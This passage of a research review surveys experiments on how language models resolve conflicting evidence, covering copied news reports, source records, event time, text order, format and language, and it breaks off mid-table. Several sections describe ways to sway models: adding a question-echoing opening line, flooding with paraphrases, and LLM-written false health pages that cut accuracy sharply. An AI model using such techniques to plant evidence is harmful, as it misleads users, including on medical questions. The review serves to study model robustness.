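Dividing the campaign's text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 27 points in Phi-4-mini, 18 in Qwen3 8B and 10 in Qwen3 4B, but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four texts that drew on separate evidence, such as a laboratory test and service data. Dividing these texts should, if anything, raise the probability more, because they have different origins. In the three models where dividing the campaign had raised the probability, dividing these texts helped less, and in Qwen3 8B it lowered the probability by 4 points.

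These averages do not show how much the effect depended on order. For the four separate pieces of evidence, dividing the text raised Qwen3 8B's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. The experiment is good evidence that record boundaries affect small models, but it does not support a general rule about the direction of the effect.

Repetition may matter mainly when answers compete. Ross and colleagues gave small models up to five documents about a fictional event, all supporting the same answer. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases of one document significantly increased the share of correct answers. Documents from different genres, such as a news article and a blog post, increased that share by 17% to 47%. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded documents that stated the answer in its exact words or nearly so. In this setting, seeing a fact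 described in several ways seems to have helped the models find it.

### News reports about invented people

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* used a simpler task with no opposing report. Instructed to act as a careful fact-checker, the model reads one or more news reports, each consisting of an outlet's name and a sentence such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima," and then answers whether the claim is true or false. The table shows how often four models accepted 80 false claims about invented people.

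| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
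| Three copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |

The claims were false only in the experimenters' invented world, and the models had no way to tell this from the prompt. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The percentages therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well a model detects lies.

Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims after three copies of a report than after one. Llama changed its answer to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and to "false" on none. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but this could be chance, since 22 claims changed to "true" and 12 changed to "false". Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

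The increase after three copies is not necessarily a mistake, because nothing in the prompt identifies the reports as copies. The notes provide a better test because both accompany the same three texts. The difference between the last two rows therefore shows how much a model uses the information about where the texts came from. Llama and phi4 hardly used it, with differences of 1 and 2 points, while the difference was 16 points for Flash and 69 for Pro.

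Pro responded to differences in wording and to notes that gave a reason for doubt, but not to a note that gave a reason for confidence. The false note of independence did not raise its acceptance of identical reports, whereas different wordings raised acceptance to 100% without any note. Adding a note that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered acceptance to 36%. Discounting the note of independence may be reasonable caution, since three identical texts are weak evidence that their writers worked independently.

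The form of the disclosure also mattered. In another version, a table listed the same wire-story number beside each outlet, with no instruction about what to conclude. Acceptance fell to 49% for Flash and 42% for Llama, both lower than with the note. It was 1% for Pro and 88% for phi4.

When the experimenters attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Pro. When the reports were worded differently, the famous names made no significant difference. These models may have treated identical text from three competing news organisations as less reliable, although the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

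### What an "Unsure" option changes

Repeating a report made Pro and phi4 accept more claims even when the experimenters added "Unsure" as a third answer. Pro accepted 11% of claims after one report, compared with 64% without that option, and answered "Unsure" for the rest. It accepted 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. phi4 accepted 33% after one report and 96% after three copies.

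The "Unsure" option also helps explain why Pro accepted no claims, true or false, that came with the one-source note. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for all of them, compared with 89% of the time for a single report. Much of its apparent overreaction came from having to choose between "true" and "false".

### Why ten copies can persuade less than three

Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with five copies than with three, and fewer still with ten. Ten copies also make the prompt longer, so the experimenters tested a version with three copies placed among seven reports on other subjects. Llama accepted 40% of claims in this version, about the same as with ten copies, so length or distraction could explain its decline. But phi4 accepted 93%, so length does not explain its decline.

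Some of phi4's answers to the ten-copy prompts hit the 64-token limit before reaching a verdict, and the experimenters counted these as rejections. Excluding them raises phi4's acceptance from 50% to 61%, still well below the 90% for three copies.

The cause of phi4's lower acceptance at ten copies remains unknown. Another possible explanation is that ten identical reports made the copying obvious, but recognising copies would probably not have lowered acceptance this much, because phi4 accepted 82% of claims when a note explicitly identified three reports as copies. Suspicion of a coordinated campaign is not a convincing explanation either, because a note attributing all ten reports to an ordinary wire story raised acceptance only to 57%. Pro showed no such decline, so a fall at ten copies is not a general sign that models discount repetition.

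### Where the two studies disagree

Repetition from a single source swayed Llama 3.2 3B in one experiment but not in the other. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the model favoured the social media value when one user's table appeared twice. In the other experiment, where it acted as a fact-checker, it accepted none of the claims when one outlet's report appeared three times, but 71% when the copies came from three outlets.

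Differences between the tasks could explain this. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two equally plausible values, so a slight influence could change its choice, and they measured the probabilities of the answers. The fact-checking task had no competing value, and the model could reject a claim by default. It also recorded only the written answer, so repetition could have made "true" more probable without changing the verdict. In addition, the second experiment used a compressed version of the model, which may behave somewhat differently.

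phi4 falls between these results. Repeating one outlet's report raised its acceptance from 21% to 62%, and spreading the copies across three outlets raised it further to 90%. The relative importance of text and names thus depends on the model and on the task, and the 30-point and 6-point shifts from the table experiment are not constants that apply elsewhere.

Other work supports this caution. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, presented repeated claims to models in a simulated social media feed and asked for several kinds of rating. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings, as it does people's, but it raised all of Qwen2.5 7B's ratings. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did not rate repeated claims as truer and was mildly sceptical of them. Most models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments also largely discounted an exact repeat of an earlier message.

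### Reasoning and newer models

Both main studies gave the models little room to reason. Schuster and colleagues read the answer from the first token, before the model could write out any reasoning. The fact-checking experiment allowed short answers and used the smallest reasoning budget available for Gemini Pro. A model that wrote out which user had posted which table might detect the repetition. The reports were also much simpler than real web pages, which give details, hedge their claims and cite other sources.

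Reasoning models did much better than the others in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, which suggests that reasoning helps. o3-mini outperformed GPT-4o, which is probably much larger. The gap between naming the better source and relying on it was also smaller in reasoning models, and in some cases absent. But their reasoning sometimes included a warning about an unreliable document, and they then copied that document's information into the answer.

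The newest models in the two main studies date from 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated either experiment with the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, in whose study Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct weight to sources explicitly labelled as copies. Schuster and colleagues' prompt is harder in one respect, because the model has to detect without a label that two tables carry the same user's name.

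*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested whether models gave up their first answer when another source disagreed. When the arguments were identical, describing the source as an expert instead of leaving it anonymous raised the share of reversed answers by 4 to 6 percentage points in GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate test compared the expert label with a neutral description in GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model from 2026. The expert label raised the share of reversed answers by 3.6 percentage points, but this difference only just reached statistical significance.

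## Changing one cue at a time

Conflicting reports usually differ in several ways at once. If one source has the better record, the newer observation and the last place in the prompt, a model that sides with it may be responding to any of these. A matched design isolates a cue by comparing two prompts that differ only in that cue. A factorial design tests every combination of several cues, so researchers can also check whether the effect of one depends on another.

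### Exchanging two sources' records

Zhang and colleagues published 500 invented scenarios in October 2026. In one, a reference binder may be in the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, but two observers disagree about where it was later. The model must say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The prompt lists eight earlier cases for each observer, along with what turned out to be true. For example, the observer who reports the upper cabinet might have been right in seven cases, and the one who reports the lower cabinet in four.

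A second version of the prompt swaps these records and changes nothing else. The swap effect is the resulting rise in how often a model chooses the lower cabinet. It is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the better record and 0 for one that ignores records.

The swap is one of five groups of tests:

| Group | What the experimenters ask or vary | Requests per scenario |
|---|---|---|
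| Recognition | Questions about the sources' records, the 10:00 location and the origin of each message | 28 |
| Combining cues | Records, quality of the observation and independence, in all eight combinations | 8 |
| Record swap | Which of two disagreeing sources has the better record | 2 |
| Competing cues | Event time and text order; repetition and new observations | 8 |
| Settled cases | A trusted record for 14:00 gives the answer | 2 |

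Each of 13 models answered all 24,000 requests separately, so when it chose a location it could not see its own answer about which source was better. The figures below come from the 300 scenarios with the tightest controls.

### Recognising the better source and relying on it

| Model | Names the better source | Record swap effect | Event time effect | Text order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
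| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could almost always tell which source had the better record, but they varied widely in how much they used that information. The swap never changed Qwen3.8 27B's choice and always changed GPT-6 Sol's. Occasional misreading cannot explain the low scores, because Qwen3.5 27B's swap effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which it had identified the better source in both versions.

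Models also find it easier to identify the better source than to recover its record. Qwen3.5 27B recovered both sources' exact counts only 54.5% of the time, and it never identified two equal records as equal. For weaker models, the recognition score can also be misleading. InternVL3.5 8B, a small open model, named the right source 79% of the time when the first source was better but 18% when the second was, because it mostly named the first.

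Reasoning may account for part of the gap between models. The experimenters turned reasoning off for the Qwen and InternVL models but used the providers' settings for the commercial models. GPT-5.4 had a swap effect of only 6.3 points at its provider's settings, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. Restating the records and adding a rule for using them raised the swap effect in two Qwen models, so the effects are not fixed.

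A large swap effect does not prove that a model weighs evidence correctly. At face value, the two records favour the better observer's answer by 7 to 1, because a source that is right half the time doesn't favour either answer. But the prompt also contains the trusted 10:00 record, and each observer saw only part of the binder's label and may have been looking at a different binder. Someone who thought the earlier record made the upper cabinet more than seven times as likely as the lower one would choose the upper cabinet in both versions, and their swap effect would be zero. GPT-6 Sol's swap effect of 100 points could come from careful weighing or from simply following the better observer's record.

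Both Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6 Sol answered every settled case correctly, so a test made up only of such cases would not have shown the difference between the two models.

### Why two tests of independence disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of independence in two ways. In the eight-condition test, two later reports came either from separate observations or from the same one. In the other test, they built up the evidence in steps. First, one messenger reported an observation. Next, the same messenger repeated it. Then a second messenger reported the same observation, and in the last step the second messenger reported a separate observation instead. The table shows how many points each step added to the choice the messages supported.

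| Model | Independence, eight-condition test | Same messenger repeats | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.7 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.4 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

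GPT-6 Sol seems to ignore independence in one test and respond strongly to it in the other. This is because both sources in the eight-condition test always have the same record, either seven correct out of eight or four out of eight, and changing that shared record moved GPT-6 Sol's choice by 94.3 points. GPT-6 Sol must therefore have chosen the reported answer at least 94.3% of the time when the records were good and at most 5.7% of the time when they were poor. As a result, the average effect of independence could not have exceeded 5.7 points.

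This may well be sensible. If the sources are right only half the time, a second independent report adds as little evidence as the first, and if they are usually right, one report may be enough to settle the question. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, with an independence effect about 38 points larger when the records were poor than when they were good. If a record of four out of eight means that a source is no better than a coin toss, independence should have had the least effect on Claude when the records were poor.

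Repeating an observation made GPT-6 Sol less likely to accept it, so more than half of the 42.3-point gain from a separate observation only offset that drop. Compared with a single message, two independent observations raised its acceptance by only 18 points. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same comparison showed a rise of 54 points, half of which came from repetition alone.

### When something happened and where the prompt mentions it

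Zhang and colleagues separated event time from text order by setting the trusted 10:00 record against reports about either 08:00 or 12:00, and by putting the record first in some prompts and the reports first in others. Reports about 08:00 describe an earlier time than the record, so they should hardly count against it, while reports about 12:00 might show that the binder has since moved. Text order is the only cue in the study that clearly should have no effect.

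GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 came close to this ideal. Qwen3.5 27B used event time but was nearly as sensitive to text order. A negative effect in the table means that the model favoured whatever came last. An average can hide where order matters. For GPT-5.4, the effect was only 1.7 points when the reports concerned 08:00 but 26 points when they concerned 12:00, so order mainly affected the cases that needed more judgment.

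### Written summaries, readings and forecasts

Conflicting reports can also differ in form, as when a clinician's note calls a patient stable but the monitor shows a decline. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) imitated such conflicts in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. They generated series of 16 readings, one per minute, of a risk between 0 and 1, and asked models to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. They also used a program to write short summaries of the series in words, without figures, for example that risk "increased steadily". To create a conflict, they paired the readings from one series with a summary of another that led to the opposite answer. They tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

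The models did very well when given only the correct source. When the sources conflicted and nothing indicated which was right, accuracy measured which source a model preferred rather than its skill. The four Qwen3 models favoured the readings, and some of the larger ones fell below 50% accuracy when the summary was correct. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relied more on the summaries, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at interpreting numbers.

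Three other tests added a cue:

- Recency: the sources covered different periods, with times shown, and the newer one was always right. Models followed this cue most consistently.
- Reliability: the experimenters replaced half of the readings with "nan", the code for a missing value, or added a note that the summary used partly corrupted data. The undamaged source was always right, but models followed this cue less reliably than recency.
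- Outside forecast: a forecasting tool that had analysed the same observations predicted a value on the wrong side of 0.5. This caused the largest errors. When the observations came first and the forecast second, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 9B often had almost no correct answers. Llama and Mistral resisted the forecasts much better.

The reliability result is weaker evidence of a flaw than it may seem. In one prompt, the surviving readings fell from 0.36 to about 0.16, and the summary described the risk as high. The experimenters counted "high" as the correct answer because they had decided that the damaged source would be wrong. But missing readings do not make the remaining ones false, so a careful reader could have trusted them.

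The models' deference to the forecasts is harder to justify. The forecasts were always at least 0.5 away from the true next value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the risk usually changed by less than 0.1 per minute. A model could have identified a forecast as implausible by comparing it with the last few readings. Kawada and Kellis found a similar deference in arithmetic, where models kept less of their own view after a tool result than after a user's statement.

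### The same facts in another format

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a claim's format affects its influence in *Format as a Prior*. They took 4,000 claims from ConflictBank, a public collection of contradictory evidence, and paired each with three counterclaims. In one case, a politician is either a deputy in Barcelona's provincial government or a member of the European Parliament. GPT-4o mini converted the supporting texts into tables, infoboxes (Wikipedia-style fact boxes) or knowledge graphs, which are lists of facts such as "film – has director – Isao Takahata". For each of ten models, the researchers removed claims that the model could produce without any documents. They also randomised the order of the evidence.

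The models mentioned both claims in only 3% to 24% of answers when the two sides had different formats, compared with 11% to 44% when both were plain text. The prompt asked for a concise answer in both conditions, which discourages mentioning both claims but doesn't explain the difference. These rates also depend on the claims, since some pairs are not strict contradictions (a politician can hold two offices, for example).

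Models that chose one side generally preferred plain text and knowledge graphs to tables and infoboxes. But converting a long text into an infobox also removes details and arguments. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same facts in each format. Among answers that took one side, models chose a table over text 40% of the time, a knowledge graph 34% and an infobox 24%. Models still preferred text, but tables now did better against it than knowledge graphs did, so the original ranking of structured formats partly reflected differences in content.

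Models also preferred tables, graphs and infoboxes with more entries, and ones whose punctuation was intact rather than damaged. Both preferences may be reasonable, because detail and careful formatting can be signs of a good source. The experimenters also forced three models to divide their attention equally between the two pieces of evidence. Attention determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next word. The models then mentioned both claims more often, but their preferences between formats hardly changed.

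### Contradictions planted in long texts

Most of these experiments place the conflicting reports close together, where they are easy to compare. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) instead hid three incompatible statements in long documents and varied their position, repetition, layout and relevance to the subject. Models almost always gave one answer confidently, without mentioning the contradiction. They relied more on repeated statements, and they often favoured some invented names over others because of their form. Kurfalı (2026) calls the failure to reveal a contradiction "conflict blindness". Unlike a hallucination, such an answer has support in the context, but it omits the evidence against it.

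*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) uses matched prompts to test whether the language of a text affects which of two conflicting claims a model follows. For example, one news article names John Delcroft as the original singer of Cinderfax, a fictional band, and another names John Ashwren. In one version, the Delcroft article is in English and the Ashwren article is in Chinese. The other version swaps the languages. A model that answers Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second has followed the Chinese text both times. The researchers compared English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish in 12 models, and asked each question in all five languages.

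The models favoured every other language over Russian. In the longest texts, of about 25,000 words, GPT-5 mini followed the English article in 93 comparisons with Russian and the Russian one in 4. The models could generally find the answer when all the articles were in Russian, so poor comprehension does not explain this. In the longest texts, the models favoured Chinese overall, although GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini favoured English. The three models developed in China showed broadly the same pattern as the others.

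By Östling and Kurfalı's counts, GPT-5 mini's choice followed language in 97 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, or 81%. Across all ten language pairs, the share was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 54% for GPT-5.2. Some of these cases may be accidents, since any change to a long prompt can tip a close decision, but accidents would not favour English in 93 of the 97 cases between English and Russian. Östling and Kurfalı write that language was decisive in fewer than 10% of cases, but they divide each pair's count by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together, instead of by 120.

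The language of the question also mattered. In cases where the choice made by Command R7B, a small Canadian model, followed the articles' language, the model always sided with the Russian article if the question was in Russian, but did so at most 27% of the time if the question was in another language. Two people who ask about the same documents in different languages could therefore get different answers.

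The rate of conflict blindness depends heavily on the instructions. The standard prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name. With texts of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 answers under this prompt and in 1,113 (37%) when the instruction was removed. For GPT-5 nano, removing it raised the number from 1 to 367 with short texts, but the number reached only 12 with long ones. Most answers still didn't mention the conflict, but the instruction partly explains why almost none did under the standard prompt. Östling and Kurfalı also cite a study in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

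### Which effects recur across studies

The date of an event has the most consistent effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it shifted the responses of every model with usable results in the expected direction, by at least 17 points. It was also the cue that the small models in Carletti and colleagues' study followed best. A separate observation also increased acceptance in every model that Zhang and colleagues tested for it, by 5 to 75 points.

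The effect of text order has no consistent direction. Carletti and colleagues found that later evidence usually had more influence. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5 27B favoured later text by 44 points and Qwen3.5 9B favoured earlier text by 21. *MillStone* (2025) describes a similar split in the original ConflictBank study, where larger models favoured later evidence, though Carletti and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among the Qwen3 models. Order effects were mostly small among the newer commercial models.

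Whether a model prefers text or numbers also depends on the materials. Qwen3 8B and 14B favoured readings over written summaries in Carletti and colleagues' study, but plain text over tables in Liu and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the summaries in the first study left out all the figures, while the texts in the second contained at least as much detail as the tables.

The effect of repetition may depend on whether the prompt reveals that the repeated statements are copies. Repetition made statements more influential in the long documents and in Schuster and colleagues' tables. Zhang and colleagues' prompts state which observation each message comes from, and in that study most models changed little when a messenger repeated a message. GPT-6 Sol's 23-point drop resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction to the note about copying in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*.

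Small changes in wording can matter more when sources conflict than in ordinary questions. When Carletti and colleagues changed the answer letters or their order, Qwen3 4B's accuracy shifted by about 20 points if its sources conflicted, but by 1 point if it had a single source. In Zhang and colleagues' more natural scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's independence effect fell from 55 to 32 points and GPT-5.4's swap effect rose from 6 to 16. Qwen3.8 27B's swap effect stayed at exactly 0, and GPT-6 Sol's stayed at exactly 100.

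## Real documents on disputed questions

The scenarios in the previous section describe each observation in a sentence or two. Real web pages contain arguments and hedged claims, omit information, and draw on studies that other pages also use. To test how models handle such pages, researchers collect pages on both sides of a disputed question and then add, remove, reorder or rewrite them.

### Collecting both sides

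The usual method comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then built a dataset called ConflictingQA in four steps:

1. They turned each question into two statements, one for each answer, and searched Google for both.
2. They took the text of up to 20 results per search, without the web address, date or headings.
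3. They had two language models label the answer that each page supported, and kept a page only if the labels matched.
4. They cut each page down to the passage of 512 tokens that was most similar to the question.

For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

The "yes" and "no" labels on the aspartame passages don't record where the evidence comes from or who has a financial interest in the answer. The "yes" passage reports a large observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. The "no" passage quotes officials of two industry associations, who have such an interest, and says that regulators have approved aspartame. It also mentions a French study of 100,000 adults that found a slightly higher risk but could not prove the cause. This appears to be the study behind the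 "yes" passage, so the two sides may partly share a source.

### Relevance and signs of credibility

Wan and colleagues showed a model two passages supporting opposing answers to a question, in both orders, and told it to use only these texts. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and measured its win rate, which is how often the model gave the answer the passage supported. They then edited the passages and compared the change in win rate with the change from a harmless edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

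Edits that made a passage look more relevant to the question raised its win rate most. For example, adding "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself to the top of the passage raised the win rate substantially. Other edits, such as adding scientific references, were based on studies of what people find credible. These mostly had no effect or lowered the win rate.

The opening line adds no evidence, so its effect on the models is hard to defend. Ignoring the references is less clearly a mistake, because a reference added to a finished text is weak evidence that the text is right, and anyone who wants to mislead a model can add one. The passages also did not include the name of the site, so the models could judge credibility only from the writing.

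Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing single passages were on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. All five models date from 2023, and none weighed more than two passages at a time.

### Several documents on each side

Naphade extended the method to larger groups of documents with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, or about nine documents per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the documents. Naphade checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 99.

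The two sides have nearly the same number of documents, but their quality differs. The labelling models rated evidence as strong if it contained features such as citations, data or expert testimony. They rated 14% of the documents for "yes" and 5% of those for "no" as strong, and three quarters of all documents as weak. Naphade considered the ratings too subjective to use in the experiments. Some passages are barely evidence. For example, one passage for "no" on whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions is just the bibliographic entry of an article about poverty in Liberia.

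In the main experiment, Naphade gave models only documents that opposed their initial answer, up to ten at a time. They were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. The earlier discussion of flip thresholds used Llama's results, and the other three models show the same pattern:

| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct documents | Threshold, paraphrases |
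|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, but each change took more documents on average. Naphade compares the first result to the illusory truth effect in people and concludes that the models are "vulnerable heuristic followers".

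### Are the models following heuristics?

Repetition can have had only a limited effect with distinct documents. When these changed Llama's answer, it took 1.27 documents on average, so the first document was enough in at least 73% of cases.

Naphade's curves for Llama also show that distinct documents did better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, while paraphrases did better when there were more. With one document, neither condition contains any repetition, so a difference at that point must come from the rewriting or from the choice of document.

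The supply of documents could explain part of this later lead. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so many questions would run out of distinct opposing documents long before the limit of ten, while a program can always write another paraphrase. Some questions may have flipped only in the paraphrase condition because only that condition had a sixth or seventh text. A fair comparison would stop both conditions at the same number of texts.

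Even without this problem, the experiment could not show that the models gave more weight to repetition than to independence. The prompt identified the texts only by number, with no source or date, and Naphade also told the paraphrasing model to vary the wording significantly. Because the models were not told which texts were paraphrases, Bara's proof applies, and treating the texts as independent was not clearly an error. The results do show that rewriting one document can sway these models, which matters for security.

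In another test, which is closer to a real conflict, each model started with one document for each answer before receiving more. Paraphrases had a smaller advantage here, and flips were rarer. In Llama, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did, but in some smaller models, paraphrases remained stronger in certain cases. When Naphade asked the models about the disagreement, they detected conflicts at least 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the right answer at least 76.2% of the time.

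The order of the documents had a modest effect. With one document on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

### Three other results from GroupQA

Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would matter most if removed, then removed each document in turn to see which one changed the probability of "yes" the most. Llama named the right document on 26% of 200 questions, which is poor but better than the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among nine documents. Removing one document at a time is an imperfect standard, because if three documents make the same point, removing any one may change the probability very little, even if that point decided the answer.

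The finding that larger models respond less to documents is less secure. Naphade fitted a curve to ten models that predicts an average shift in probability of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, but the main results list a shift of only 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B. That figure may be a net change, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel, because it is close to the rise in Llama's average probability of "yes" from 0.681 to 0.688. The average shift reported for DeepSeek-R1 8B (0.075) may not be an average of absolute shifts either, because such an average cannot be smaller than the net change over the same questions (0.078). Net changes would also explain why, as noted earlier, Llama had a tiny shift but a much larger flip rate.

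Naphade also reports that reasoning changed the probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models answered before reasoning about the evidence, so this doesn't show what they would have done if they had reasoned first. The average is also a net change, so larger increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

### What real documents make harder to measure

Experiments with real documents can reveal influences that researchers would not think to build into an invented table. Wan and colleagues' opening line is an example because it changes how relevant a passage is to the question, whereas two tables that differ only in a birth date are equally relevant. Real passages also contain the vague claims, digressions and partial support that a search system retrieves.

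Researchers who use real documents give up two advantages of invented worlds. They have no correct probability to score answers against, and the model may already favor one answer. Training data about aspartame or nuclear power may still influence a model's answers even when it is instructed to use only the supplied texts.

The search method also removes a bias that matters in practice. Someone who types "aspartame is harmful" will probably get mostly pages that agree. The researchers search for both answers and drop any question without a document on each side, so their models usually see a much more even selection. Less one-sided searches can also turn up contradictions. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which searches for a quarter of open-domain questions returned contradictory evidence, even when the questions were unambiguous.

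### Health pages with a known answer

Unlike many disputed questions, questions about medical treatments often have an accepted answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as duct tape for warts. Human assessors had already judged real web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added false pages that language models had generated in six ways, from paraphrasing a harmful page to writing one from scratch.

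In the main test, the model received a question with either one page or no page. The table shows how often two OpenAI models' answers agreed with the medical consensus when the user asked the question neutrally.

| Page in the context | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Helpful | 95.3% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
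| Harmful | 70.3% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Harmful, paraphrased | 83.4% | 62.9% | 85.5% | 57.7% |
| Helpful, with its facts reversed | 78.8% | 34.5% | 82.9% | 37.1% |
| False page written from scratch | 19.2% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 2.6% |

Pages written from scratch reduced accuracy by far the most, to below 5% for all six models on the general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to the pages' fluent writing and broad coverage of the topic. The pages' relevance to the question may also have contributed, because the model that wrote them worked directly from the question, and Wan and colleagues found that such relevance makes a passage persuasive.

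Paraphrasing made harmful pages less damaging. This differs from the result in GroupQA, but here the model saw only one paraphrase at a time, so repetition could not have affected the result. The comparison with the original harmful pages isn't exact, because the number of paraphrases per question depended on the number of helpful pages, so some questions had more weight than they did among the originals.

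The models resisted false pages much better on COVID-19 questions than on the other questions. Without any page, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets, so a difference in initial accuracy can't explain this. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more carefully on COVID-19 misinformation. The models may also have been more confident about COVID-19 because so many training texts discussed it. The published error margins can't settle finer comparisons. They are too narrow because the calculation assumes that hundreds of pages are independent cases, when the pages concern only 22 or 27 questions.

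The user's wording also affected accuracy. When GPT-4.1 had no page to read, its accuracy on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% if the user assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended an ineffective treatment. A helpful page raised it to 93.0%.

### Mixing helpful and harmful pages

When the context contains only one page, the conflict is between that page and the model's own knowledge. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 pairs of opposing pages, in both orders, and sets of ten passages, eight from one side and two from the other. They found that helpful evidence could preserve much of the model's accuracy even alongside false pages. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) reports that a single helpful document in an otherwise adversarial set brought a substantial improvement.

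A model that only counted documents would not have improved in this way. But the helpful document also agreed with the answer the model usually gave without documents, so it may have worked by reinforcing that answer. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect when they added one passage that agreed with the model's own answer to others that contradicted it. The sets of ten also cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of order, because the eight passages from the larger side always came first.

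Amirshahi then tested five models on checking scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from news reports. The models often reversed their verdicts when given a document that supported the opposite conclusion. This is not a fault in itself, because the task is to check the claim against the document. Their verdicts on pairs of conflicting documents were unstable and depended on which document came first, which is a stronger sign of a problem.

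### When the right verdict is "conflicting"

In these health tests, one side is right, but professional fact-checkers also face claims on which the evidence is divided. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection in which annotators had given each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. For each claim, the models received the annotators' questions and answers, mixed with similar items about other claims, and could not search for more evidence.

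| Model | Correct verdicts, of 300 | "Not enough information" | Accuracy of its other verdicts | Conflicting claims recognised, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
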